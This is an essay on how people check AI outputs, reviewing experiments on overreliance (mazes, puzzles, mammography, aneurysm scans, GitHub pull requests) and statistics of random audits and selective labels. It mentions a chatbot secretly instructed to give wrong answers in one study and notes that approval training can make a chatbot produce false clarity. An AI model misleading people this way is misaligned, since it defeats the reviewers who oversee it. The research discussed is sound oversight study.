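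*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule that nobody can rationally expect new evidence to move her opinion in a particular direction. Its argument is that if you think something will on average be worth less to you in a moment, it makes sense to sell it now at today's price. The dispute with Dorst is over whether a person can be rational while unsure that she has read her own evidence correctly. A hospital can mostly avoid this problem by counting fractures in a sample of scans instead of relying on the impressions of the person who checked them.

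Dorst also reports research on polarisation which found that telling people to be unbiased or accurate doesn't stop them from favouring evidence that fits their views, but instructions that get them to scrutinise both sides equally do.

### Blind analysis

MacCoun, a social psychologist, and Perlmutter, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, propose preventing the distortion with blind analysis, in which the data are altered so that scientists don't know their results until they have mostly finished analysing them (Stanford News, 2015). According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, the method needs at least two parties, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who settles on a plan before seeing it. MacCoun and Perlmutter say that a computer program can do the hiding, and that physicists in several subfields already work this way.

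In the example of the constant, a program could add the same secret number, say 5, to every result. The laboratories would then see 13, 15 and 17 instead of 8, 10 and 12, and couldn't tell which results were far from the published value. They would have to check every result for faults or check none. Either way, the average would still be 10 once the program subtracted the 5, but it would be more precise if they checked them all.

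Blinding removes the one-sidedness by hiding the clue that defenders of selective scrutiny want to use. A reviewer who had to choose her scans before seeing the AI system's reports could do no better than the last column of the table, finding about 3 errors instead of 30. A physics laboratory can accept this loss, since it often has only one number to get right and can examine all of its work. But a hospital sends out 1,000 reports, and correcting 30 of them matters more to patients than the fracture rate.

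MacCoun and Perlmutter also claim that blinding exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which prompt them to examine their theories and methods. Blind selection would give the hospital a little of this benefit. A reviewer who checked 65 blindly chosen scans would find about one missed fracture on average, whereas the selective reviewer, who opens only fracture reports, would never see one, however many she opened.

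### Clarity as a signal to stop

Someone who checks only surprising results stops checking when nothing surprises her. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) defends stopping at that point as a rule of thumb. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick sign that they have probably thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they use clarity, the feeling that things make sense, as that sign and treat confusion as a sign to keep going. He offers this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

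Relying on the feeling makes some sense, since people often find a subject easy to think about because they have a lot of experience with it. Nguyen cites a Bayesian analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who found that treating ease as a sign of truth works well when a person meets more true statements than false ones, and works better as the proportion of true ones rises. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) make a similar case for the "aha" feeling in *The Eureka Heuristic*, arguing that it helps people choose the right solution to a problem.

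The feeling of understanding becomes a problem when someone produces it without the truth. Nguyen points out that an honest explanation has to fit the facts, while a manipulator can make his as satisfying as possible. He only has to make people feel that they understand before they find the flaws. Conspiracy theories do this by giving a quick explanation for everything, including outsiders' objections.

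Nobody has to intend the deception. Nguyen describes a university that turned students' test scores into ratings for each course, each department and the whole institution. The ratings made him feel strongly that he could see how everything fitted together, whether or not they measured education. Such systems often exist for good administrative reasons. Training a chatbot on people's approval can have the same effect.

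Nguyen's remedy is to investigate ideas that seem too neat and effortless. He thinks people can learn to do this, just as people who eat a lot of processed food can learn to distrust anything a little too delicious. This works only if false clarity feels different from real clarity. People can taste that a snack is sweeter than any fruit, but a wrong draft can look as ordinary as the right ones, and then being suspicious of ordinary-looking drafts doesn't help the reviewer find it.

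Outside feedback helps in that case. Nguyen observes that people discover a theory of bridge-building is mistaken when bridges fall down, while errors about morality or complex social questions have no such obvious test. A missed fracture may be discovered when the patient returns in pain, but nobody has a reason to recheck a reported fracture rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 5%.

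## What experiments show about how reviewers allocate checking

People shown wrong AI answers will accept some of them. This doesn't show that they check too little, since even the best plan for the 10,000 drafts misses 42% of the errors in typical-looking drafts. To tell efficient checking from bias, experimenters have to vary the stakes, the effort a check takes or the error rate they give people, and several of the most alarming experiments vary none of these.

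### Paying people to check

Researchers had hoped that people would catch more AI errors if the AI explained its answers, but in most studies they didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran their maze experiments to explain why. They suspected that checking the explanations took as much effort as doing the task itself. To guess the calories in a photographed meal, for example, a person has to judge each ingredient, and checking an AI's list of calories per ingredient takes much the same work.

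With mazes, the researchers could vary that effort. When the mazes were easy, people followed the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. When the mazes were harder, so that checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people with explanations followed fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more. The effect of pay mentioned earlier comes from a separate experiment with 114 people.

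These results count against the idea that people can't help overrelying on AI, because a reflex to trust machines wouldn't depend on pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier study that forced people to think, for instance by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants in that study followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and did about as well as people working without an AI.

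Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a short model to show that a person can have good reason to follow an AI that is less accurate than she is. She earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if she solves the problem herself. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance of being right − λ ÷ (γ + β).

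Suppose a reviewer earns 6 pence for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and she would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem herself. If she would be right 75% of the time on her own, she should accept any answer that is at least 58% likely to be right. At 60%, accepting earns 3.6 pence on average, while solving the problem herself is worth 3.5 pence after subtracting the penny for effort.

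Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance because the answers are less accurate than they could have been. Her choice may still be the best use of her time if the effort really is worth a penny to her and a wrong answer harms nobody else. But if a wrong answer costs her employer a pound, she is like the reviewer who bears only part of the harm from her missed errors.

The proposed remedy is a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. In the experiment, 180 people classified 30 distorted images and could see an AI's answers and its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, but their bonus for solving the image themselves was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants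 in every group could earn at most £1.80.

The targeted bonus, which applied to the images where a check was most likely to matter, reduced overreliance and improved the results of people and AI together. When the bonus applied to every image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. The rules may have encouraged this, since an answer could earn the bonus even if it matched the AI's. We would also need to know what the effort was worth to the first group to say whether they had checked too little.

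### Telling the reviewer the error rate

Lijo's experiment is unusually clean because he set the true error rate and the stated error rate separately, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs that gave nine figures for three companies. The figures came from filings published after the model's training data were collected, so it couldn't rely on memory. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The instructions told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes.

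Lijo first measured how well partial checks work. In drafts with one wrong figure, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The gains shrink, as Koopman's law predicts. The reviewer's single lookup exposed the error about twice as often as a random one would have. The reviewer caught 89% of errors in which one company's figure had been copied to another, compared with 44% to 67% of other kinds. Copied figures were easier to find because the same number appeared twice in the draft.

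In 120 further reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The table gives the expected minutes per brief, calculated from his detection rates and the minutes he assigned to checking and to the harm from escaped errors.

| Error rate | No lookups | One lookup | All nine lookups | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 | 11.2 | 27.0 | Looked up nothing in three reviews out of four |
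| 5% | 30.0 | 23.4 | 27.0 | Looked up everything in 54% of reviews |
| 10% | 60.0 | 43.8 | 27.0 | Looked up everything in every review |

In 96% of its reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. It switched between them at an error rate close to 4.5%, above which a full check is better than none, and it wrote out that comparison in many of its replies. But at a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have been better than either, by almost 4 minutes over a full check and almost 7 over none. The reviewer therefore responded correctly to the error rate but overlooked the option in between, a mistake that lost little time in this setup.

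The false 3% rate described earlier did far more damage. It saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but 22.5% of briefs went out with wrong figures, causing an average of 135 minutes of harm per brief.

Lijo's warning about the false rate didn't help. He cites similar results from other work on AI models, in which AI judges stuck to earlier scores after being told to disregard them, and AI code reviewers did better when experimenters removed misleading information than when they warned the reviewers about it.

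The same reviewer could also check too much, again because it didn't know the error rate. When Lijo told it nothing about the error rate and gave it 20 genuine drafts from a smaller Claude model, it checked every line of all of them and had nothing to correct. The smaller model had made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, and at that rate a full check wastes time.

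Human reviewers seldom have a price list like the one in these instructions. Lijo also notes that the experiment can't show the low-prevalence effect, because none of the drafts contained an error at a stated rate of 2%, and only one did at 5%. In this effect, for which he cites Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare.

The best plan for the 10,000 drafts has the same effect. If human searchers miss rare targets because they are saving time, they should search longer and miss fewer when a miss has worse consequences. If better pay and immediate feedback don't change how many they miss, the misses aren't a choice about time.

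### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did raise the pay and give feedback, though for puzzles rather than searches. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

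Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Its errors looked typical by design because they matched what most people would have guessed.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 could use one. The people with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

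The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half of the time still did slightly better than people without one. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, access would have helped them as long as the chatbot was wrong on fewer than about 64% of the puzzles. Surrender lowered accuracy on individual puzzles but not across the whole set, and it would have looked sensible if the chatbot had been wrong only one time in twenty.

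The confidence ratings are more troubling. People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as they met more wrong answers. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk to save effort has no reason to feel surer that she is right. Their high confidence suggests that they didn't see the risk and so underestimated the chatbot's error rate. That estimate may still have been reasonable at the start of the experiment, because ordinary use of a chatbot does little to prepare people for one that experimenters have set to mislead them.

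Shaw and Nave partly accept this, writing that surrender isn't inherently irrational. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw as saying "the key issue is calibration". Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. These results are consistent with bias, but also with people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, if those who trust AI more expect fewer errors and those with higher scores find checking easier.

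The second experiment made checking harder for some of its 485 participants by giving them only 30 seconds per puzzle. A cost-benefit account would predict that they relied on the chatbot more, but they consulted it about as often as the others (50% of puzzles compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% compared with 75%). This is only weak evidence against the account, since typing a question into a chatbot also takes up some of the 30 seconds.

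In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

| | Control | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot's answer was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
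| Correct when its answer was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on all puzzles with the chatbot available | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Rejected its wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People rejected wrong answers twice as often and followed right ones slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer. But when they consulted the chatbot, they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers, and overall they did no better with it than without it.

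The remaining 58% isn't necessarily bias, because the stakes were small. Leaving aside the lottery, a participant who always copied the chatbot would earn about 10 cents per puzzle, and one who always worked alone would earn about 13. Few people would think hard for an extra 3 cents. But checking an answer can be much quicker than finding one. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle. Participants who could check this way gave up easy money by not doing so, though the experiment doesn't show how many could.

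Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should weaken people's deference if that deference depends on how accurate they think the AI is. But participants had feedback on only about six puzzles with the chatbot, which gave a wrong answer on roughly three of them. Suppose a participant starts out believing that chatbots are wrong 5% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen one error in 20 answers. After three errors in six puzzles, she should expect an error rate of about 15%, so she would still have good reason to follow the chatbot. Pay and feedback also changed together, so we can't tell which caused the effect. Giving one group only pay and another only feedback would separate the effect of a change in stakes from that of a change in beliefs.

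### Evaluators who know the AI is sometimes wrong

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, avoided the problem of hidden errors by telling evaluators that the model was right most, but not all, of the time. They studied how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered two-choice questions on subjects they knew little about, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. They could all talk to the model freely, and half first had to read its arguments for both answers.

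Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so losing one point of accuracy on its right answers would cancel a gain of three points on its wrong ones. Someone with no knowledge of the subject can score 75% by always agreeing with the model, which is a sensible choice when a way of checking can't beat that score.

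In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, some with the model's guidance on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

This pattern may reflect a bias towards confirming what they had read, but an unbiased reviewer would show it too. Suppose 25% of answers are wrong and an hour of research reveals 60% of the errors. If a reviewer finds no error in an answer, the chance that it is right rises from 75% to about 88%. She should become more confident in every answer that survives her search, including the wrong ones she missed. Showing bias requires comparing her gain in confidence with how often the surviving answers are right.

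Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Part of the gain may therefore have come from participants simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. The questions that led to longer conversations may also just have been harder. Either way, the data give little reason to think that questioning a model for longer is an effective check on it.

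### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

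| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large drops, even for experts. But the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to expect a lower error rate than the 30% they met in the next 40 cases. A radiologist who initially thought every error rate equally likely should expect 8.3% after ten correct suggestions. Even a cautious one who assumed the highest rate compatible with those suggestions at 95% confidence would have assumed 26%. With a true rate of 30%, ten correct suggestions in a row would happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

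The error rate a reader expects from the system affects whether she should trust its opinion or her own. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own and her errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system is wrong 8.3% of the time, then in 100 cases it will be right and she will be wrong about 18 times, and the reverse will happen about 7 times, so she should usually go with the system when they disagree. At the true rate of 30%, those numbers are 14 and 24, and she should usually go with herself. So a well-calibrated reader could have followed many of the wrong suggestions because the first ten cases led her to expect too few errors.

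This assumes that she knew the first ten suggestions were correct. If nobody told her, she knew only that she hadn't noticed a mistake. If she would notice half of the wrong suggestions, she would have about a 20% chance of noticing none in ten cases even if the system were wrong 30% of the time. After ten such cases, she should expect an error rate of about 17%, twice what she should expect if she had known the answers. At that rate, when she and the system disagree, each is right about as often as the other, so a disagreement is a good reason to look again. Readers who weren't told the answers but deferred as though they knew the system's first ten suggestions were correct would have been overtrusting it.

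We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether readers were deferring efficiently or were biased, because it varied neither the stakes nor what readers knew about the system. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology news site, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers the comparison within each reader strong, but notes that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Even a careful radiologist might look less closely when no patient is affected.

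Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than more experienced ones to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Following such suggestions leads to unnecessary tests, while following one that understates suspicion can leave a cancer untreated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had flagged at least one harmless feature. The radiologists didn't know this, and had first seen five examples in which the software was right.

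The false alarms mostly misled beginners. The three inexperienced readers rated the flagged vessels as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. But the beginners also gained the most, finding 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. All three groups were faster with the software, by 24% on average.

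Whether the beginners' extra suspicion was a mistake depends on how the harm of missing an aneurysm compares with the harm of an unnecessary follow-up scan, and readers overwhelmingly thought missing one was worse. Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. That resembles the earlier case of a reviewer who expects more blame for a missed error than the harm justifies, and training in how often the software is wrong wouldn't remove the legal pressure.

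Kim and colleagues chose their 20 scans for the software's correct detections and false alarms, not for aneurysms that it missed. For a reader using detection software, an unflagged scan is the typical-looking output. Many readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about unflagged scans. If that assumption is wrong, reading these 20 scans would not correct it.

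Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI didn't flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This is close to a direct demonstration that people search typical-looking cases less and miss errors as a result. However, an efficient reader would also search unflagged cases less. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the results don't show how often readers would miss cancers this way in practice.

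The best evidence about practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews. In it, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. With AI support, readers did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, as missed ones might, were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). So less reading overall was compatible with equal or better results, even if individual readers missed some cancers. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

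Two other studies in the review concern training and the long-term effects of using AI. In one, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases reasoned worse than those whose advice had none. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In the other study, 19 endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before it came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study covered only three months before and three months after the change, and other changes could explain the drop. But if using AI weakens people's own ability to find errors, the mean search time rises, and the search model doesn't account for that.

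### Programmers who approve more over time

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, but complacency may take months to develop. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They made 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

Yu and colleagues put each reviewer's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%, although the typical pull request didn't get smaller. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

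Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserve more trust. They may have been overloaded, so that changes waited longer and were then approved, which fits a rise in the median waiting time from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have started approving by reflex. Yu and colleagues favour the third explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but they don't rule out the others. They reason that if reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, approvals would have risen but reviewers would have inspected changes as closely as before.

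That last step is wrong on the search model, since a reviewer who learns that errors are rarer should check less as well as approve more. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to fix. If the agents' code improved, reviewers who read it as carefully as before would comment less and approve more, so the close link between approving and not commenting is weak evidence of how carefully they read.

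Yu and colleagues also found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a change in the reviewers. But all four main agents received updates in 2025, so improvements in all of them would also produce this pattern.

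Yu and colleagues also fitted a model for each reviewer and found that approval rose with the number of reviews done and hardly at all with the calendar date. But a reviewer's count rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate with a median of 17 reviews per person. Approval could also rise with experience because the code gets better, if reviewers who write the agents' instructions learn to write better ones.

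Yu and colleagues say that they have no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. An independent check of a few hundred approved pull requests from early and late in the period could test this. Reviewers would have been right to relax, at least partly, if the share with defects stayed the same or fell as approvals rose, but they would have relaxed too far if that share rose.

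## What stays unknown when typical outputs go unchecked

Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the GitHub reviewers were right to approve more, because nobody had measured how often the agents' code was wrong. Most reviewers don't know the error rate of the work they check either. The argument for checking typical-looking drafts lightly depends on that rate, and the calculations so far have mostly assumed that the reviewer knows it, which is the argument's weakest premise. A reviewer learns the rate mainly by finding errors, and she finds few in drafts she barely checks.

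### How light checking confirms itself

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 typical drafts, 20 of which contain an error. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, she has a 9.5% chance of finding each one, so she finds about two. If she assumes that she found them all, she estimates the error rate at 0.2% instead of the true 2%. Checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below 0.85%, so she concludes that even 30 seconds per draft was too long.

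Reading more drafts in the same way doesn't help. After 100,000 of them she would have found about 190 errors and would feel much surer of the 0.2%.

She could correct the estimate by dividing the number of errors she found by her chance of finding one, but this requires the mean search time, and her records are misleading. The errors she finds within 30 seconds take about 15 seconds on average, which makes 30 seconds seem long enough to find most errors. Even if she knew the true search time, finding two errors would be compatible with any error rate from about 0.25% to 7.6%. Complaints from people who use the drafts help only a little. If she hears about one in ten of the errors she misses, her estimate rises to about 0.4%, still below the threshold.

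A reviewer who starts out knowing the true error rate and follows the best plan can still end up here if, after each batch of 1,000 typical drafts, she resets her estimate to the rate of errors she found.

| Batch | Error rate she believes | Time per draft | Errors found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 4.3 minutes | 11.5 |
| Second | 1.15% | 1.5 minutes | 5.3 |
| Third | 0.53% | none | 0 |

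By the third batch she has stopped reading typical drafts, so she can no longer learn from her own work that she was wrong. She spends long enough on odd drafts to find about 96% of their errors, and her estimate of their error rate settles at 19.1% instead of 20%. Updating this way, she keeps checking a group only if its true error rate is at least 3.4%, which is four times the threshold. Real reviewers don't update so mechanically, and the estimates of one who remembers that she misses errors will fall more slowly. But she underestimates the error rate much more for typical drafts than for odd ones, so the gap between their error rates will look wider to her than it is.

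### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers in machine learning call this the selective labels problem, a term Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss her court date only if the judge releases her. The known outcomes therefore come from people whom judges chose to release, and they are a poor guide to how well an algorithm would do with the others.

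In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. He could look up whether a borrower had repaid if the AI system would have refused someone a loan officer had accepted, but if the system would have accepted someone the officer had refused, there was no loan to look up. D'Amour explains that without further assumptions, the data give only a best case and a worst case for the AI system. The gap between them grows in proportion to the number of people the system would have accepted and the officers refused.

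If a reviewer picks 100 of 1,000 typical AI drafts as she sees fit, checks them thoroughly and finds errors in two, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 0.2% to 90.2%. The higher figure is implausible, but to rule it out she has to assume something about the 900 drafts she didn't open. Those drafts are probably safer if she picked the ones that made her slightly uneasy, but they may well be worse if she picked the shortest.

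Medicine has an older name, "verification bias," for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes, who showed in 1983 that a diagnostic test can look more or less accurate than it is when only selected patients get the definitive test.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for such selection by giving more weight to the kinds of case that reviewers seldom check. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections require every case to have some chance of being checked. This is rarely true, because the cases that experts all find easy to dismiss never enter the data. Reweighting therefore can't correct for typical drafts that every reviewer would pass unread, since there are no observations of them to reweight.

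Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem by using the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. A team of reviewers could do something similar. If the team assigns drafts at random and one reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of hers, enough to find about 95% of the errors, the error rate she finds is a fair estimate for everyone else's drafts.

Reviewers can learn about the cases they skipped with less risk than banks or courts can. To find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, a bank has to lend to her and risk the money. Any error in an unread draft is already there, and anyone can find it by taking the time to read the draft.

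### Learning from a few drafts

Even a reviewer who reads typical drafts thoroughly may underestimate their error rate if she has read only a few. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half read the odds. The others could press two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one gamble, as often as they liked before choosing.

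In one choice, which resembles the reviewer's, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who had read the odds and 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

The students who pressed buttons stopped after a median of 15 draws, and 78% of the time the rare outcome came up less often than its probability implied, as one would expect from small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, about 392 will see it once or never and about 323 will see it three times or more. What the students saw affected their choices. When the rare outcome was bad and had come up less often than expected, they chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% otherwise.

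Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it does, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond what sampling error would produce. Sampling error alone is enough to mislead a reviewer, because errors in typical drafts are so rare that a short run of careful checks often turns up none.

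Other reviewers will happen to find two errors in their first 15 drafts and overestimate the error rate. They will then check more, which will gradually correct their estimates. Reviewers who found no errors may stop checking, which would leave their underestimates uncorrected. So a team whose members each learn from their own experience tends to end up trusting typical drafts too much, even if its first impressions were right on average.

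### Random audits

A random audit estimates the error rate by thoroughly checking outputs chosen at random. Because every output is equally likely to be chosen, the sample's error rate equals the overall rate on average, regardless of which outputs the reviewer thinks look safe.

The most useful result for auditors concerns samples with no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n audited drafts are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

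q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n.

If the rate were higher than that, a sample of n outputs would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher.

| Audits, all clean | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Lijo uses this rule to work out how many clean audits would justify not checking. With a threshold of 0.85%, a reviewer needs 352, all on the same kind of task. Quick looks can't replace these audits, even in larger numbers. A 30-second look is about a tenth as likely as a thorough check to find an error, so 1,000 quick looks that found nothing would show only that the error rate is below about 3.1%.

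The audits have to be thorough, which makes them slow. At 15 minutes each, 352 audits take 88 hours and still miss 5% of the errors, so strictly she needs about 370. If the errors include omissions, the auditor may have to redo part of the work, since reading the draft won't reveal what was left out. Redoing 352 of Lijo's 90-minute briefs would take 528 hours.

If the true error rate is 0.5%, the reviewer would be right to stop checking, but there is only a 17% chance that all 352 audits are clean. If she finds one error, she needs about 560 audits with no more than that one to justify stopping. She should choose the number of audits beforehand, because extending from 352 to 560 only after finding an error raises the chance of passing a group whose rate is exactly at the threshold from 5% to 7.6%.

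Frequent failures take fewer audits to detect than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether researchers still understand the work that AI systems do for them. If a quarter of the audits would fail, 17 randomly chosen ones have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. Errors in typical drafts are much rarer, and if 2% of drafts had one, it would take 228 random checks to have the same chance of finding one. Under the paper's proposal, auditors can choose some cases because they are risky, but the paper recommends keeping a portion random so that an organisation can track how the results change over time.

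Around 200 audits would be a good test for the reviewer who believes the error rate is 0.2%. The chance of finding three or more errors is less than 1% if she is right, and about 75% if the true rate is 2%.

### Why the estimate expires

An audit measures the error rate for the drafts it sampled. That rate can change when the model is updated or when the mix of inputs changes. In the image-counting example, the error rate of typical-looking answers rose from 0.4% to 2.2% when the share of unusual images rose from 1% to 5%. A reviewer who audited the first mix and then stopped checking would have had an accurate estimate only until more unusual images arrived.

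*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a rule for fraud departments. A system may decide a class of cases without an analyst only where fresh randomised audits support it, and analysts decide all other cases. The rule uses only audits whose results are already in, since it can take a while to learn whether a suspected fraud was real.

Reviewers can do the same by continually auditing a few drafts. Suppose a team audits 30 typical drafts a week and an update raises their error rate from 0.2% to 2%. The chance of finding at least one error is 45% in the first week and 91% within four weeks. But 352 audits take twelve weeks at that pace, and many AI systems change more often than that. Such a team may never have a certificate that is both current and strict enough, and would then have to decide on weaker evidence. If the stakes are high, it should keep checking.

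### Using early audits to place later ones

An even random sample of all outputs is simple, but it isn't always the cheapest way to learn. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that has many kinds of AI output and a fixed budget for human labels. According to a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, the firm should give each kind a number of labels in proportion to the square root of

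importance × remaining variation ÷ cost of a label,

where the remaining variation is how much the human answers still vary after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions.

Under this rule, a team estimating the overall error rate of the 10,000 drafts should divide its audits in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. The standard deviation is 14% for typical drafts and 40% for odd ones. That gives 1,330 for the typical group and 200 for the odd group, so 87% of the audits should go to typical drafts. If the team wanted to catch errors instead, it would start with the odd drafts.

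A firm doesn't know the remaining variation in advance, so Ye and colleagues designed a method that learns it from the same labels. Each new label goes to the kind of output where it is expected to improve the estimates most. For kinds with few labels, the method uses a deliberately high guess of the remaining variation. This guards against the self-confirming loop, because a kind that nobody has checked keeps its high guess and so gets labels.

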